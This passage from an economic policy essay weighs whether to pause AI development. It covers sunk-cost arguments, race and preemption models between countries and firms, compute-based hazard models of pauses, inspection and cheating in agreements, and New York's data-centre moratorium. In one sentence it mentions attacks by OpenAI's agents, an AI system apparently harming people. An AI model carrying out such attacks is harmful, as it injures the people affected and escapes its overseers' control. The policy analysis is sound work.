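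Before applying the test, people have to include the good reasons described earlier in the figures. If spending 80 billion instead of 8 would make them doubt that another 4 billion is enough, they should raise the estimate of 4. If the government would have less money left for better projects, it should compare only the options it can still afford. Kelly's reason can be counted as a benefit of finishing. In the second row, it would have to be worth more than 1.5 billion to change the decision, and anyone who relies on it should be willing to defend a figure that large. Without this requirement, people could justify continuing any failing project by saying they care about not wasting money.

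An argument can pass the test and still be wrong, because past spending may distort the estimates. Arkes and Blumer asked some people to rate the plane's chance of financial success from 0 to 100. Those who had already spent most of the budget gave an average of 41, compared with 34 for those who had spent nothing. If the government's forecasters exaggerate benefits in the same proportion, a project worth 4.1 billion will look as if it is worth 5 billion. Finishing then appears to gain 1 billion but really gains about 0.1 billion, and the government should stop.

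A government can reduce this problem, but not eliminate it, by asking for forecasts from people who had no part in starting the project. In a version of the plane question where people judged a company they did not run, the share in favour of finishing fell from 85 to 64 percent. That was still far higher than the share who approved the spending when the company had not yet spent anything.

### Arguments about AI investment

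The test can be applied to the public arguments about whether the United States can afford to slow AI down.

| Argument | What it relies on | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A halt would put people out of work and could cause a recession | Future losses | Valid, but the size of the loss needs evidence |
| A halt would waste the hundreds of billions already spent | Past spending | Fallacious, unless "waste" means the loss of future use |
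| Companies have promised too much to stop now | Payments already made, or penalties still to come | Undecidable without the contracts |
| Companies should have thought of the danger before investing | Past blame, or the effect on future investors | Undecidable from what Sanders said |
| Existing data centres can still serve customers | Future income | Valid for running them |

David Sacks's warning that the country could not afford to go backwards passes the test, because it would be just as strong if companies had spent half as much, as long as the same jobs and share prices depended on their continuing. He exaggerated the loss, but that is a mistake about the figures rather than a sunk cost fallacy. Trump's claim that the American economy needed Jensen Huang back at Nvidia was also about the future, though Trump did not explain what would go wrong without Huang.

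None of these officials openly argued that the country must continue because of what companies have already spent. Denton's remark about the waterway is an example of that argument, and people may well make it about AI in future. Claims about "waste" can also include sunk costs. Suppose a company bought a chip for $40,000, and the chip would earn another $8,000 after running costs before it became obsolete. A ban on using it would waste that $8,000 of future value. Anyone who puts the waste at $40,000 is counting sunk costs.

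Arguments based on commitments, such as the $3 trillion that the largest American technology companies have promised, are harder to judge. If a company has to pay a supplier whether or not it takes delivery, the payment is effectively sunk, and only the value of the goods should affect whether it accepts them. If a speaker cites the total without saying how much of it the companies could still avoid paying, listeners can't tell whether the argument is a fallacy.

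In reply to the recession argument, Senator Bernie Sanders said the companies should have considered the danger before they invested. His brief remarks can also be read in two ways. He may have been warning against encouraging reckless investment, which is a valid argument about future behaviour. Or he may have meant that the losses do not count because the companies brought them on themselves. That would be the sunk-cost fallacy in reverse, since it uses past conduct to dismiss future harm.

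Supporters of regulation can make the same mistakes. If companies have spent heavily on complying with a rule that turns out to be useless, that money is no reason to keep the rule. A government that has paid to develop a way of pausing AI should not order a pause to show that the money was well spent. But if a rule still does some good and costs little to keep because companies have already adapted to it, that low cost is a valid reason to keep it.

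### Keeping assets running and building more

A good reason to finish or keep using something may not justify building another. Finishing the government's project would cost 4 billion and bring 5 billion. An identical second project would cost the full 12 billion and bring the same 5 billion, a loss of 7 billion. Starting the first project was a mistake for the same reason, and it is worth finishing only because the government has already spent most of the money.

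The gap can be just as wide for AI chips. An owner who kept an Nvidia H100 running after its rent had fallen to $0.59 an hour, as in the earlier example, would earn about $1,700 a year after running costs. At that rate, a new H100 bought for $40,000 would take about 24 years to pay for itself, but companies expect such equipment to last six years at most. The owner should therefore keep running the chips it has but buy no more. A busy data centre is weak evidence that the country needs another one, unless the rent also covers the cost of building it.

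The recession argument has the same limit. It gives a government reason to avoid a sudden halt, but it does not show that investment should keep growing.

Arkes and Blumer quote a nuclear industry executive who wanted to get more plants under construction before opponents noticed. By the time they challenged the licences, he said, so much would already be built that "no one in their right mind will stop us". Arkes and Blumer call this reasoning irrational, but the executive could have been right, because finishing a mostly built plant costs much less than building one from scratch. A regulator who ignores sunk costs entirely may still decide to let it open.

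Rational lock-in occurs when past investment has changed future costs and benefits so much that continuing is now the better choice. Suppose a technology does 1 more unit of harm than good every year, forever. At a discount rate of 5 percent, the benefit of stopping it is 20. Stopping would cost 10 today, in lost jobs and failed loans, but the cost rises by 2 every year as the economy comes to depend on the technology. A government that stops it now gains 10. After five years, the cost has reached 20 and the gain has disappeared. From the sixth year on, the government should let the technology continue, even though stopping it at the start would have been better overall.

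In this example, people who say it is too late to stop are wrong in the early years, and they become right later only because nobody stopped in time. A government that expects to face such a choice should therefore estimate how fast the cost of stopping is rising, as well as how high it is today.

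## Whether competition removes the value of waiting

An investor gains by waiting only if the opportunity is still there afterwards. In the earlier example, a project costing 100 was worth about 9 to someone who invested immediately and about 29 to someone who waited a year for news. If a rival has a 50 percent chance of taking the project during that year, waiting is worth about 14, which is still better than investing now. The investor should invest immediately only if that chance is above about 69 percent.

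But the rival is making the same calculation, so the chance isn't fixed. If each investor expects the other to move in a year, each will want to move slightly sooner, and then sooner still. Economists call this preemption. When two identical investors compete for a prize that goes entirely to the first mover, each invests as soon as the project barely pays, and waiting has no value. People who say that no country or company can safely slow AI development usually have this kind of contest in mind.

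### When rivals rush and when they wait

Competing firms do not always rush to preempt each other, as Weeds showed in *Strategic Delay in a Real Options Model of R&D Competition* (2002). In her model, two firms can each pay once to start a research project aimed at the same patent, whose value changes randomly over time. Each active project has a fixed chance of succeeding each year, and the first to succeed wins the patent. A firm that starts first therefore has a head start but may still lose.

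Sometimes one firm starts early to get ahead and the other follows later, which leaves both worse off than if they had waited. In other cases both hold back because each knows that starting would provoke the other to start. Weeds compares firms that hold back to long-distance runners who stay in a pack until someone breaks away near the end.

The values below come from her formulas, with a discount rate of 4 percent, a 5 percent chance of success each year, and a patent whose value has no tendency to rise or fall. Each value is the ratio of patent value to research cost that a firm requires before it starts research. The ratios are high because success is likely to take years.

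| Volatility of the patent's value | Firm with no rival | First of two rivals | Second of two rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 3.6 | 2.2 | 4.5 |
| 40% | 6.7 | 10.4 | 10.4 |

At 20 percent volatility, the first firm starts much sooner than it would without a rival. At 40 percent, the firms can wait together, and they wait longer than a firm without a rival would. They may still rush if each fears the other is about to start, but both do better by waiting. If the yearly chance of success rises from 5 to 20 percent, waiting together is no longer stable even at 40 percent volatility, because a head start is too likely to be decisive.

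AI has features of both cases. Its future value is very uncertain, which favours waiting. But there would be reason to rush if AI systems could soon improve themselves, because a short lead might then decide the contest.

### A catastrophe that both sides would suffer

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, adds a disaster that would harm the winner and the loser equally. Two countries are racing to deploy general AI. Deploying it costs I, and the technology is worth V if it is safe. The probability that it is safe is p, which rises with the time spent on safety research. If it is not safe, each country suffers a loss of D. The country that deploys first is the leader, and the follower gets a share S of the value. Their expected payoffs are:

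Leader: (1 − S)pV − (1 − p)D − I

Follower: SpV − (1 − p)D

The expected cost of catastrophe, (1 − p)D, is the same in both lines. When a country compares leading with following, this cost cancels. As long as the follower gets less than half, the country prefers to lead if

V > I / [(1 − 2S)p].

D does not appear in this condition. It does appear in the condition for the leader to expect a gain from deploying:

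V > [I + (1 − p)D] / [(1 − S)p].

If V meets the first condition but not the second, each country deploys even though it expects to lose by doing so. Tan calls this range of values the suicide region.

Suppose deployment costs 10, the AI has an 80 percent chance of being safe, each country would lose 100 in a catastrophe, and only the first country to deploy gets the AI's value. If that value is 25, the leader expects to gain 20, lose 20 to the risk of catastrophe and pay 10 for deployment, for a total of −10. The follower avoids the deployment cost but still faces the risk of catastrophe, so its expected payoff is −20. Each country therefore tries to deploy first, even though both would get zero if neither deployed.

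| Cost of catastrophe to each country | Each prefers to lead once AI is worth | The leader expects a gain once AI is worth | The two countries together gain once AI is worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 12.5 | 25 | 37.5 |
| 100 | 12.5 | 37.5 | 62.5 |
| 200 | 12.5 | 62.5 | 112.5 |

A worse catastrophe widens the range because it raises the value at which deployment becomes worthwhile without changing the value at which the race begins. The figures in the last column are higher because they include the loss to both countries. Tan leaves out losses to everyone else, which would raise these figures further.

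For the same reason, Tan doubts that a limited disaster would stop the race. It might persuade both countries that a catastrophe would be worse than they had thought, but the cost of a catastrophe, D, cancels whatever its size. A limited disaster could even speed them up if each thinks its own AI is safer than its rival's. Suppose each believes its own AI has an 80 percent chance of being safe and its rival's only 70 percent. If a catastrophe would cost 50, each will deploy once the AI is worth 6.25, compared with 12.5 when each trusts its rival's work as much as its own. If it would cost 100, each will deploy even a worthless AI to keep the other from deploying first.

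A disaster could still slow the race in Tan's model by changing the countries' beliefs about the chance of catastrophe. If both lowered their estimate of p from 80 to 40 percent, each would wait until the AI was worth 25 instead of 12.5. They would still move far too early, since the leader would not expect a gain until the AI was worth 175.

### Liability and prize-sharing

Tan concludes that voluntary agreements will fail unless something changes the payoffs. One of his proposals is a penalty that only the leader pays, which makes leading less attractive relative to following. If the leader had to pay 100 when its AI proved unsafe, each country in the example would wait until the AI was worth 37.5, the point at which the leader expects a gain before counting the penalty. A penalty of 200 would raise this to 62.5, the point at which the two countries expect a combined gain. Tan's general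 rule is therefore to set the penalty at twice D.

Nobody could collect such a penalty after a global catastrophe, so Tan wants developers to pay a deposit before they deploy. They would lose it for deploying without an independent safety certificate, even if nothing went wrong. In his formula, however, developers pay the penalty only if the AI proves unsafe. A deposit of 40 that the leader is certain to lose has the same effect in the example as a penalty of 200 that it has a one-in-five chance of paying. Tan accepts that nobody could post twice the cost of global ruin, but a smaller deposit would still delay deployment. A deposit would be easier to impose on companies than on countries, which have no regulator above them.

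Tan also proposes sharing the AI's value between the winner and the follower. If the follower received 40 percent, each country in the example would again wait until the AI was worth 62.5. With an equal split, leading would never be better than following. He suggests a windfall clause, a binding promise to share extraordinary gains from AI. The promise would be hard to enforce, because a winner that dominated its rival in every field, as Tan assumes it would, could break it.

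Requiring developers to wait before release can lead them to release less developed models. Qi (2026), in *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems*, models two firms competing to release first. Suppose each would release after 12 months of development, and a regulator then requires a three-month wait after a firm declares its model finished. If firms cannot improve their models during the wait, both declare after nine months. They release at the same time as before, but with less developed models. A minimum safety standard avoids this because a firm gains nothing by submitting a model that will fail. The result depends on the ban on improvements during the wait, and Qi does not consider what a regulator might learn in that time.

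### When the cost of catastrophe does not cancel

Tan compares deploying first with letting the rival deploy. This leaves out the possibility that neither deploys. Let q be the probability that the rival will deploy if a country holds back, and suppose again that the winner takes everything. If both countries get zero when neither deploys, a country should deploy only if

V > [I + (1 − q)(1 − p)D] / p.

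When q is one, D drops out and the formula gives Tan's result. For any lower q, a worse catastrophe gives a country more reason to hold back. If the AI is worth 25 and a catastrophe would cause a loss of 100, a country should deploy only if it thinks the rival is more than 50 percent likely to do so anyway. This threshold rises to 75 percent for a loss of 200 and 95 percent for a loss of 1,000. D therefore cancels out only if the country is nearly certain that the rival will deploy.

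Tan recognises this when he contrasts AI with nuclear weapons. A country that does not launch a first strike can expect to survive, so the more destructive a war would be, the stronger its reason not to start one. He also accepts that if monitoring showed a rival was far from being able to deploy, a country could ignore the race and weigh its own gains and losses. He expects this to last only until one side gets close to deploying, because the other might then rush out an unsafe system.

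The cancellation also requires the risk to be the same no matter who deploys or whether one side waits. If the leading country can use a pause to make its AI safer and still finish first, waiting reduces the danger to both sides. In simulations from *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a one-year pause by the leader alone lowers the chance of catastrophe from 80 to 29 percent.

### When restraint is stable

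Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), researchers at the American policy research organisation RAND, reach a more hopeful result in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*. In their model, two countries each choose whether to develop general AI at a normal pace or to develop it faster but less safely. The country that develops it first receives A and the other receives B. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. A country that keeps to the normal pace while its rival accelerates has a smaller chance, x. If either accelerates, both suffer a catastrophic loss of c.

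Restraint by both is stable if

c > (0.5 − x)(A − B).

The right side is what a country gains on average by accelerating alone. The loss from catastrophe has to exceed only part of the first mover's advantage, because accelerating improves the odds of being first but does not guarantee it. Suppose being first is worth 100, being second is worth 20, and a country that holds back alone has a 20 percent chance of being first. Restraint is then stable if the loss from catastrophe is above 24. The table shows one country's payoff on either side of this limit.

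| What the two countries do | Payoff if the catastrophic cost is 10 | Payoff if it is 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 60 | 60 |
| Only this country accelerates | 74 | 44 |
| Only the rival accelerates | 26 | −4 |
| Both accelerate | 50 | 20 |

When the cost is 10, the countries face a prisoner's dilemma: each does better by accelerating whatever the other does, although both would prefer to hold back together. When the cost is 40, a country should hold back if it expects its rival to do so, but it should still accelerate if it expects the rival to accelerate, since 20 is better than −4. The catastrophic cost cancels in that last comparison, as it does in Tan's model.

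Abraham and colleagues also let the countries choose a pace over many rounds, with general AI arriving at an unknown time. With a catastrophic loss of 40 and a 10 percent chance that general AI arrives in any given round, restraint breaks down if accelerating earns more than about 1.8 extra per round before it arrives. Commercial success before general AI can therefore undermine restraint even when both countries fear the final result.

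Others also think the problem is mainly trust. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that countries racing for superintelligence face a trust dilemma. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, finds that adding cumulative catastrophic risks to a race could create conditions for cooperation. A 2026 essay, *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, considers a choice between building superintelligence and not building it. Once the risk of catastrophe exceeds 10 percent, each side will stop if the other does, assuming a catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good. The 10 percent threshold doesn't depend on how bad it would be to lose the race.

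The essay's result depends on how much leaders value winning. Leaders who cared only about their own lifespans and accepted Bostrom's go/no-go calculation would want to build at any risk below 97 percent, even if their rivals had stopped.

Tan replies to Abraham and colleagues that they describe countries deciding whether to begin a race, whereas he describes one that has already begun. But rivals can sometimes stop a race in progress. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, model two firms that are already racing, each of which can stop for good at any time. Stopping prevents further risk, and the firms keep earning from what they have built. Suppose a firm could increase its profits by 8 percent a year by advancing while its rival stands still. If each sees immediately when the other stops, both will stop by the time the yearly risk of disaster reaches 8 percent. The first to stop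 knows that the other will see this and no longer find it worthwhile to continue.

This result requires fast detection and trust. If news of a stop travels slowly, the firms may race until there is a disaster. They certainly will if each thinks the other is too likely never to stop. Better monitoring doesn't always help, because it can tempt each firm to wait for the other to stop first.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) considers firms that can slow down and speed up again, when the danger depends on how far AI is ahead of safety. When the risk is low, the firms race. At intermediate risk they may either race or hold to a safe pace, and when the risk is high enough, racing is no longer stable. This is the opposite of Tan's result, because here each firm can respond to the other's pace. Holding back is harder if firms can hide their newest models, because a firm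 can build a larger lead before its rival notices.

### A moratorium out of self-interest

In Abraham and colleagues' model, one country's haste creates the same danger whoever wins. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) instead makes the danger depend on how carefully the winner worked. A state that races accepts a 15 percent risk of catastrophe if it wins. A state that waits in order to work on safety avoids that risk if it still wins, but it is less likely to win.

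They measure the harm from a catastrophe in units of the benefit from winning safely. The winner's advantage is 1 if the loser gets nothing and 0.7 if the loser still gets 30 percent as much as the winner. Another number describes technological uncertainty. When uncertainty is low, a small advantage in capability or speed is likely to decide the race. The table applies their formulas to two equally capable states.

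| Winner's advantage | Uncertainty | A state pauses if its rival does when catastrophe costs more than | It pauses even if its rival races when catastrophe costs more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 5.9 |

A smaller winner's advantage makes a mutual pause easier because losing the race is less bad. Greater uncertainty also makes it easier because cutting corners adds less to a state's chance of winning. If one state races while an equally capable rival pauses, the racing state wins 82 percent of the time when uncertainty is 0.1, but only 68 percent when it is 0.2.

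A gap between the states makes agreement harder. Suppose the winner takes everything, uncertainty is 0.1, and one state is far enough ahead to win 73 percent of the time if both make the same choice. The leader will join a mutual pause if the loss from a catastrophe exceeds 0.4, but the laggard will join only if the loss exceeds 2.8, because racing is its best chance of catching up.

The model may understate how hard it is to pause. It assumes that a pause removes all the risk and that a state that pauses can still win, so pausing in the model is closer to careful development than to a legal ban on building superintelligence. If racing carried a risk of 5 percent instead of 15, two equal states would keep a mutual pause only if they put the harm from a catastrophe above 2.9, rather than 1.6. Two of the paper's contributors belong to the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a ban.

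Tan and Roussel et al. both allow one side's AI to be safer than the other's, but they draw opposite conclusions. Tan argues that a country has a reason to hurry if it believes its AI is safer. In Roussel et al., a state can make its AI safer only by slowing down, so it has a reason to wait. Which view is more realistic depends on whether safety work takes time that a developer could have used to get ahead.

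### Evidence that could decide between the models

The fact that companies and countries are racing does not show whether competition removes the value of waiting. Tan points out that the United States and China accelerated in 2024 and 2025 while experts were warning of catastrophe, as his model predicts. But Abraham and colleagues would expect the same if the two governments thought the danger was small or did not trust each other. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause when its safety measures fell behind. Qi reports that the company's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, said stopping alone "wouldn't actually help anyone" if rivals continued. This is not decisive either, because his reasoning fits both a prisoner's dilemma and a contest in which both sides would stop if they trusted each other.

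Fudenberg and Koh report that in January 2026 an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would support a pause if he knew that all his competitors would pause too. He replied, "I think so". Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed that this would be better, but said that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to achieve. Their answers suggest that they do not see themselves in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each would keep going even if the others stopped, though such statements commit them to little. How rivals responded to one company's verified slowdown would be much stronger evidence.

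The response to accidents is another test of Tan's model. When Amodei called for slower development, partly because of the attacks by OpenAI's agents, Hassabis, Sam Altman and Elon Musk soon supported the idea. Tan would expect little to change unless governments also introduced liability or prize-sharing. If companies actually slowed down without either, that would count against his model, but their leaders' public support for the idea does not.

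The size of the winner's advantage is partly observable too. If followers keep catching up within months and retain their customers, the loser's share is well above zero and the case for rushing is weaker. But this evidence comes from systems that have not given anyone a decisive advantage, and those who favour racing expect more capable AI to be different. Better evidence would be whether a developer's lead grows once its AI does most of the research.

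Monitors would also need to compare how quickly they can detect a breach with how far a developer could get in the meantime. If a company can train a much better model in three months and inspectors need six to notice, its rivals have little reason to trust it. Regular reports on internal models and how companies divide their computing power would help measure both, and would show how much safety work slows a developer down.

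## Whether a pause can stay temporary and keep options open

A pause keeps options open only if people can end it when they want to. In the earlier example of an investor who can wait a year for news, waiting would still be better than investing immediately if the chance of the wait becoming a permanent ban was below about 69 percent.

A pause also has drawbacks, which have to be weighed against what researchers learn in the meantime. People live with the existing AI models for longer, customers wait for better ones, and a rival that keeps adding chips can catch up faster if it decides to cheat.

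### State hazard and step hazard

State hazard is the risk per month from having a model of a given capability in use. Step hazard is the risk from advancing to a stronger model, whose properties nobody yet knows. A developer that takes twice as long to reach the same capability faces the same total step hazard, but twice the total state hazard, because each model is in use for twice as long. Slowing down therefore increases the danger unless someone uses the extra time to make AI safer. A full pause removes step hazard while it lasts, but state hazard continues.

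The economist Li Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, models a company that divides its compute among customers, capability research and safety research. The hazard at any moment is

[h(F) + k(F) · v] · e^(−S).

Here F is the capability of the best model, and v is how fast that capability is rising. h(F) is the state hazard, k(F) is the step hazard per unit of progress, and S is the stock of safety knowledge. Adding 0.69 to S halves both hazards for the current model and every later one. If the hazards over the whole period add up to H, the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). By catastrophe, Gan means that people lose control of AI for good.

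Gan takes his main numbers from a worked example by Lifland and colleagues, who proposed that the United States slow its own companies first. The example covers the period from when AI can fully automate software engineering to when it outperforms top experts at almost everything. At full speed, this period lasts 18 months and carries a 75 percent probability of catastrophe. Lifland and colleagues think a government cap on each company's risk could reduce that probability to about 40 percent. Gan treats the cap as equivalent to a 12-month pause, which implies that a month of safety research at the usual rate removes 8.3 percent of all later hazard.

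These inputs are judgements, and nobody has measured how much risk safety research removes. Gan notes that one group of forecasters put the chance of misaligned AI taking over by 2100 at 25 percent, and that surveys of AI researchers report medians of 5 to 10 percent.

### Why early months are worth more

Suppose the company pauses for a short time and then continues exactly as it would have done. Each month of the pause lowers the total hazard by about

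mA − w,

where A is the hazard still to come, m is roughly the share of it that a month's research removes, and w is the monthly hazard of keeping the current model in use. The table applies Gan's formulas to his main scenario, with safety research continuing at its usual rate.

| Month in which the pause begins | Later hazard removed per month | Hazard of waiting per month | Net reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
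| 0 | 0.119 | 0.002 | 0.117 |
| 6 | 0.116 | 0.005 | 0.111 |
| 12 | 0.106 | 0.018 | 0.088 |
| 15 | 0.090 | 0.051 | 0.039 |
| 17 | 0.057 | 0.183 | −0.126 |

At the start, the current model is fairly harmless and almost all of the hazard is still to come. Three quarters of the hazard comes in the last three months. By month 16, the current model is so dangerous that another month with it adds more hazard than the research removes.

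Bostrom recommended fast progress first and a short pause once the AI system exists, because he expected researchers to learn faster from the real system. Gan tests this with a 12-month pause in which a company moves its capability researchers' compute to safety. In the main scenario, the company does best to pause immediately, which leaves a 15 percent risk. If safety research becomes three times as productive by the end, and half of what researchers learn at the start no longer applies by then, the best time to begin the pause is month 9.2. Either change alone barely moves the best time.

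Pausing too early is the smaller mistake in these two cases. If Bostrom's expectation is right, a company that pauses immediately faces a 30 percent risk instead of 27 percent. If it is wrong, a company that waits until month 9.2 faces a risk of about 24 percent instead of 15 percent, by the same formulas.

"Early" here means soon after AI can automate software engineering. Gan's result therefore does not conflict with Amodei's doubts about a pause in 2023.

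### Repeating the same path with less compute

In Gan's scenario, a company's compute doubles every six months, so it quadruples in a year. At full speed, the company spends half of its compute on capability research. If it starts a year late, an eighth of its compute provides the same research capacity as half would have a year earlier. It can then reach every milestone exactly one year late and use the rest of its compute for something else.

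Gan's main policy uses this fact by having the company devote all its compute to safety research for 12 months. The company then repeats the full-speed path with an eighth of its compute and keeps the rest on safety, finishing in month 30. The probability of catastrophe is 8 percent, compared with 75 percent at full speed, and customers lose 13 percent of the value of AI services over five years. The 8 percent figure assumes that safety research is only 69 percent as productive as in the main scenario. At the main scenario's productivity, the risk is 2 percent.

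Customers would get no services for 30 months, which would feel like a bigger sacrifice than the 13 percent five-year loss suggests. That loss is modest only because later services are so much more valuable. A milder version, with 7.5 months of pure safety research and 39 percent of compute for customers afterwards, reduces five-year services by 4.1 percent. It leaves an 8 percent risk if safety research is as productive as in the main scenario.

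Gan designed the policy to keep two promises that a government might make: to hold the combined hazard from three leading companies below about 5 percent a month, and to delay no milestone by more than a year, roughly the time a rival would need to catch up. Without any safety knowledge, the final model's state hazard would be 57 times the permitted level, so researchers must halve it almost six times. With all compute on safety, each halving takes 2.9 months, so the work would take about 17 of the company's 30 months. If research is less than 57 percent as productive as Gan assumes, no policy can keep both promises. His own policy works at 69 percent or above, and he leaves open whether any policy works in between.

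If safety research achieves nothing, slowing down can make catastrophe more likely. One rule Gan examines limits capability research to a small, fixed share of compute, which also delays the end by a year. Without useful safety research, this rule raises the probability of catastrophe by about 5 percentage points, because people spend longer with each dangerous model.

The 8 percent result also depends on compute growing at the same rate whatever the company does. A company without customers for 30 months would struggle to pay for new chips, and investors who expected a long pause would order fewer. Gan lists the fixed growth rate as a limitation. He also assumes the danger ends once AI outperforms the top experts, for example because AI still under control then helps people control its successors.

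### How growing compute shortens an agreement

Growing compute also helps a country that cheats. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan models two countries that both stop capability research but continue safety research. The follower is six months behind, and about 81 percent of its initial progress comes from what it picks up from the leader. This source shrinks as the gap closes, so the follower would need 12 months, not six, to catch a leader that had stopped.

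During the pause, both countries keep adding compute. A follower that secretly resumed development after one year would need only 8.6 months to catch up, and one that resumed after two years would need only 5.7 months. The gap between their models would not have changed, but the leader would have less than half as long to discover the breach and respond.

Gan then works out how long both countries would want to keep such an agreement. Each gets 2.5 if both pause and 1.0 if both race. A country that cheats gets 3.2 unless its rival responds in time, in which case both end up racing. A country therefore gains by cheating unless the chance of timely detection is at least 32 percent.

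As the follower's catch-up time shrinks, inspectors have to work faster to keep that chance at 32 percent, and this costs more. Neither country will spend more on inspections than the 1.5 it gains from the agreement. At the cost Gan assumes, spending stays within that limit only while the follower's catch-up time is at least 6.9 months, which is true until month 18.9.

| Change to the example | Last month in which the agreement can hold |
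|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Inspections cost half as much | 31.8 |
| Inspections cost twice as much | Never holds |
| Both countries do the same safety research, and inspectors verify it | 25.5 |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months instead of six | 10.9 |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader | Never holds |

Gan's calculation stops at 31.8 because the planned three-year pause would then end before a cheater could catch up. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the worked example, has proposed that the United States and China agree to a five-year pause. In most versions of Gan's example, a pause that long would outlast the countries' willingness to pay for inspections.

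A 32 percent chance of detection is enough to make cheating unattractive, but a country that cheated anyway would succeed about two times in three. An agreement that had to guard against a reckless government would need much better inspections.

The dates depend heavily on payoffs that Gan chose for illustration. He assumes that a race carries a 40 percent risk of catastrophe. When he instead uses the 80 percent that his main scenario implies for two racing countries, the leader would at first rather let a cheat go ahead than join the race. Its threat to restart is then not credible, and the agreement can hold only between months 6.1 and 10.4. He also assumes that being overtaken is a serious loss in itself, although in his scenario a leader that waited out the full three years while the follower cheated would still reach the final milestone first.

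A treaty could remove this time limit by restricting new chips as well as training. But when the pause ended, companies would have no more compute than when it began. They would again need half of it for capability research to keep to the original pace, leaving less for safety and customers. Negotiators would have to choose between a longer-lasting agreement and more compute for safety and customers afterwards.

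### How a pause can do harm

In Gan's analysis, countries and companies carry out the pause as planned. Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* lists more than a dozen ways a real pause could go wrong.

AI development might continue out of sight during a pause. Companies might move to less cautious countries, or signatories might run secret programmes. An exemption for national security might shift the work to the military, where it would be less open and more focused on weapons.

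A pause could also do harm if everyone obeyed it. It might cause a recession and make people see the world as a fight over limited resources. People would face the dangers of existing AI for longer, along with other dangers that better AI might have reduced. Governments might build a powerful surveillance system to enforce the pause. If chips and algorithms kept improving during the pause, AI might advance explosively once it ended. Economists and AI researchers call this an overhang.

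Pausing, or calling for a pause, could also make later attempts at caution harder. If a pause came too early, people might decide it had been pointless and refuse another when they needed it. If nobody heeded a call for a pause and no disaster followed, the public might stop believing warnings.

One critic replied in comments on the paper that most of these cases describe a failed pause and give no reason to think a successful one would be harmful. This is true of cheating and relocation, but a government deciding whether to attempt a pause has to consider how likely the pause is to fail. The critic has a stronger answer on surveillance, which is that governments control nuclear material and chemical weapons without global totalitarianism, and large data centres are currently no harder to control. On the overhang, he replied that a proper pause would also stop progress in chips and algorithms.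 That would require governments to police research that people can do with far less equipment, which raises the surveillance concern again.

Gan's model is a limited answer to the overhang argument. In his scenario, a year's pause at the start lowers the probability of catastrophe by almost 5 percentage points even if nobody learns anything from it, because the company restarts with more compute and spends less time with each of the later, more dangerous models. The result assumes that moving twice as fast only doubles the step hazard per month. If the hazard more than doubles, the overhang could increase the risk.

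Bostrom's final worry is that a temporary pause would become permanent. He compares the decision to launch superintelligence with getting into cold water, where a swimmer who intends to go in can keep finding that now is not the moment. The delay could also continue without any weakness of will, because the people in charge are seldom very old or very ill and so personally gain from waiting. By the time they are old, younger people with the same reason to wait may have replaced them.

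Bostrom thinks competition would normally prevent endless delay, so the risk of a pause becoming permanent depends on who imposes it. A company that pauses while it is ahead has to resume when a rival catches up. A government moratorium can last longer, especially if it results from a political movement that has made the idea of superintelligence shameful. A strictly enforced global ban is the most likely to become permanent, since nobody could continue. Bostrom therefore sees more promise in limited agreements, such as one in which the United States and China suspend large training runs for a fixed period and let inspectors check that their biggest data centres are idle.

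The critic answers that a global pause would have no fixed length and would end when the world agreed either that AI was safe or that the risk was worth taking. This supports Bostrom's point more than it refutes it, because if ending a pause requires worldwide agreement, a few determined governments could keep it going indefinitely.

### New York's one-year moratorium

On 14 July 2026 New York Governor Kathy Hochul ordered the first statewide moratorium on large data centres in the United States, and set a time limit on it. According to Beveridge & Diamond's *New York Enacts First Statewide Moratorium on Data Centers*, the state's environmental regulator must stop reviewing incomplete permit applications for new or expanded data centres that can use at least 50 megawatts of power.

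New York's pause on new hyperscale data centers lasts up to one year. It does not cover local permits or projects whose state applications were already complete, according to MeriTalk SLG's *New York Pauses New Hyperscale Data Centers for Up to One Year*. It also exempts facilities used mainly for manufacturing, medical care, education or research.

Officials have to use the pause to gather information. The Department of Public Service is preparing a general study of data centres' environmental effects, while the state writes environmental standards and rules to protect electricity customers. Randolph (2026), in *Why New York State put giant data centers on hold*, describes the year as time to work out how to measure these effects, and thinks New York could become a test case for other states. The order meets one condition for option value that many proposed pauses do not, because it makes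 officials responsible for gathering the information needed for the later decision.

Hochul argued that data centres threaten to "hike up utility bills, deplete our natural resources" (Washington Examiner, *Hochul to sign one-year ban on data center construction*, 2026). The volume of applications supports her case for acting quickly. By May 2026, requests to connect data centres to New York's grid totalled almost 12 gigawatts, of which more than 8 gigawatts had been requested in 2025 (Linklaters, *New York Becomes First U.S. State to Impose a Statewide Data Center*). Many of these projects may never go ahead, but a data centre that does open may use power for 15 years or more.

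The main argument against the moratorium is its cost. The headline figure in Bisnow's *N.Y. Governor Signs First Statewide Data Center Moratorium, Halting $10B Of Development* (2026) is the value of the affected projects, not the cost of delaying them. In the Carnegie study's model, opening a year late cost the owner just over 5 percent of a data centre's value. If that applied here and every project would otherwise have gone ahead, a one-year delay would cost the owners roughly $500 million. New York could lose more, because developers can build in another state and may not come back.

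Others think Hochul's moratorium is too weak. The legislature had passed its own one-year moratorium in June, by 44 votes to 16 in the Senate and 102 to 39 in the Assembly, according to Best Law Firms' *New York State Legislature Passes First-in-the-Nation Data Center Moratorium*. In early December, lawmakers were still making that criticism, and a bill to regulate data centres strictly was on its way to her desk. *New York Lawmakers Say the State's Data Center Moratorium Doesn't Go Far* (Dalban, 2026) reports that many upstate residents and environmental advocates want her to sign it.

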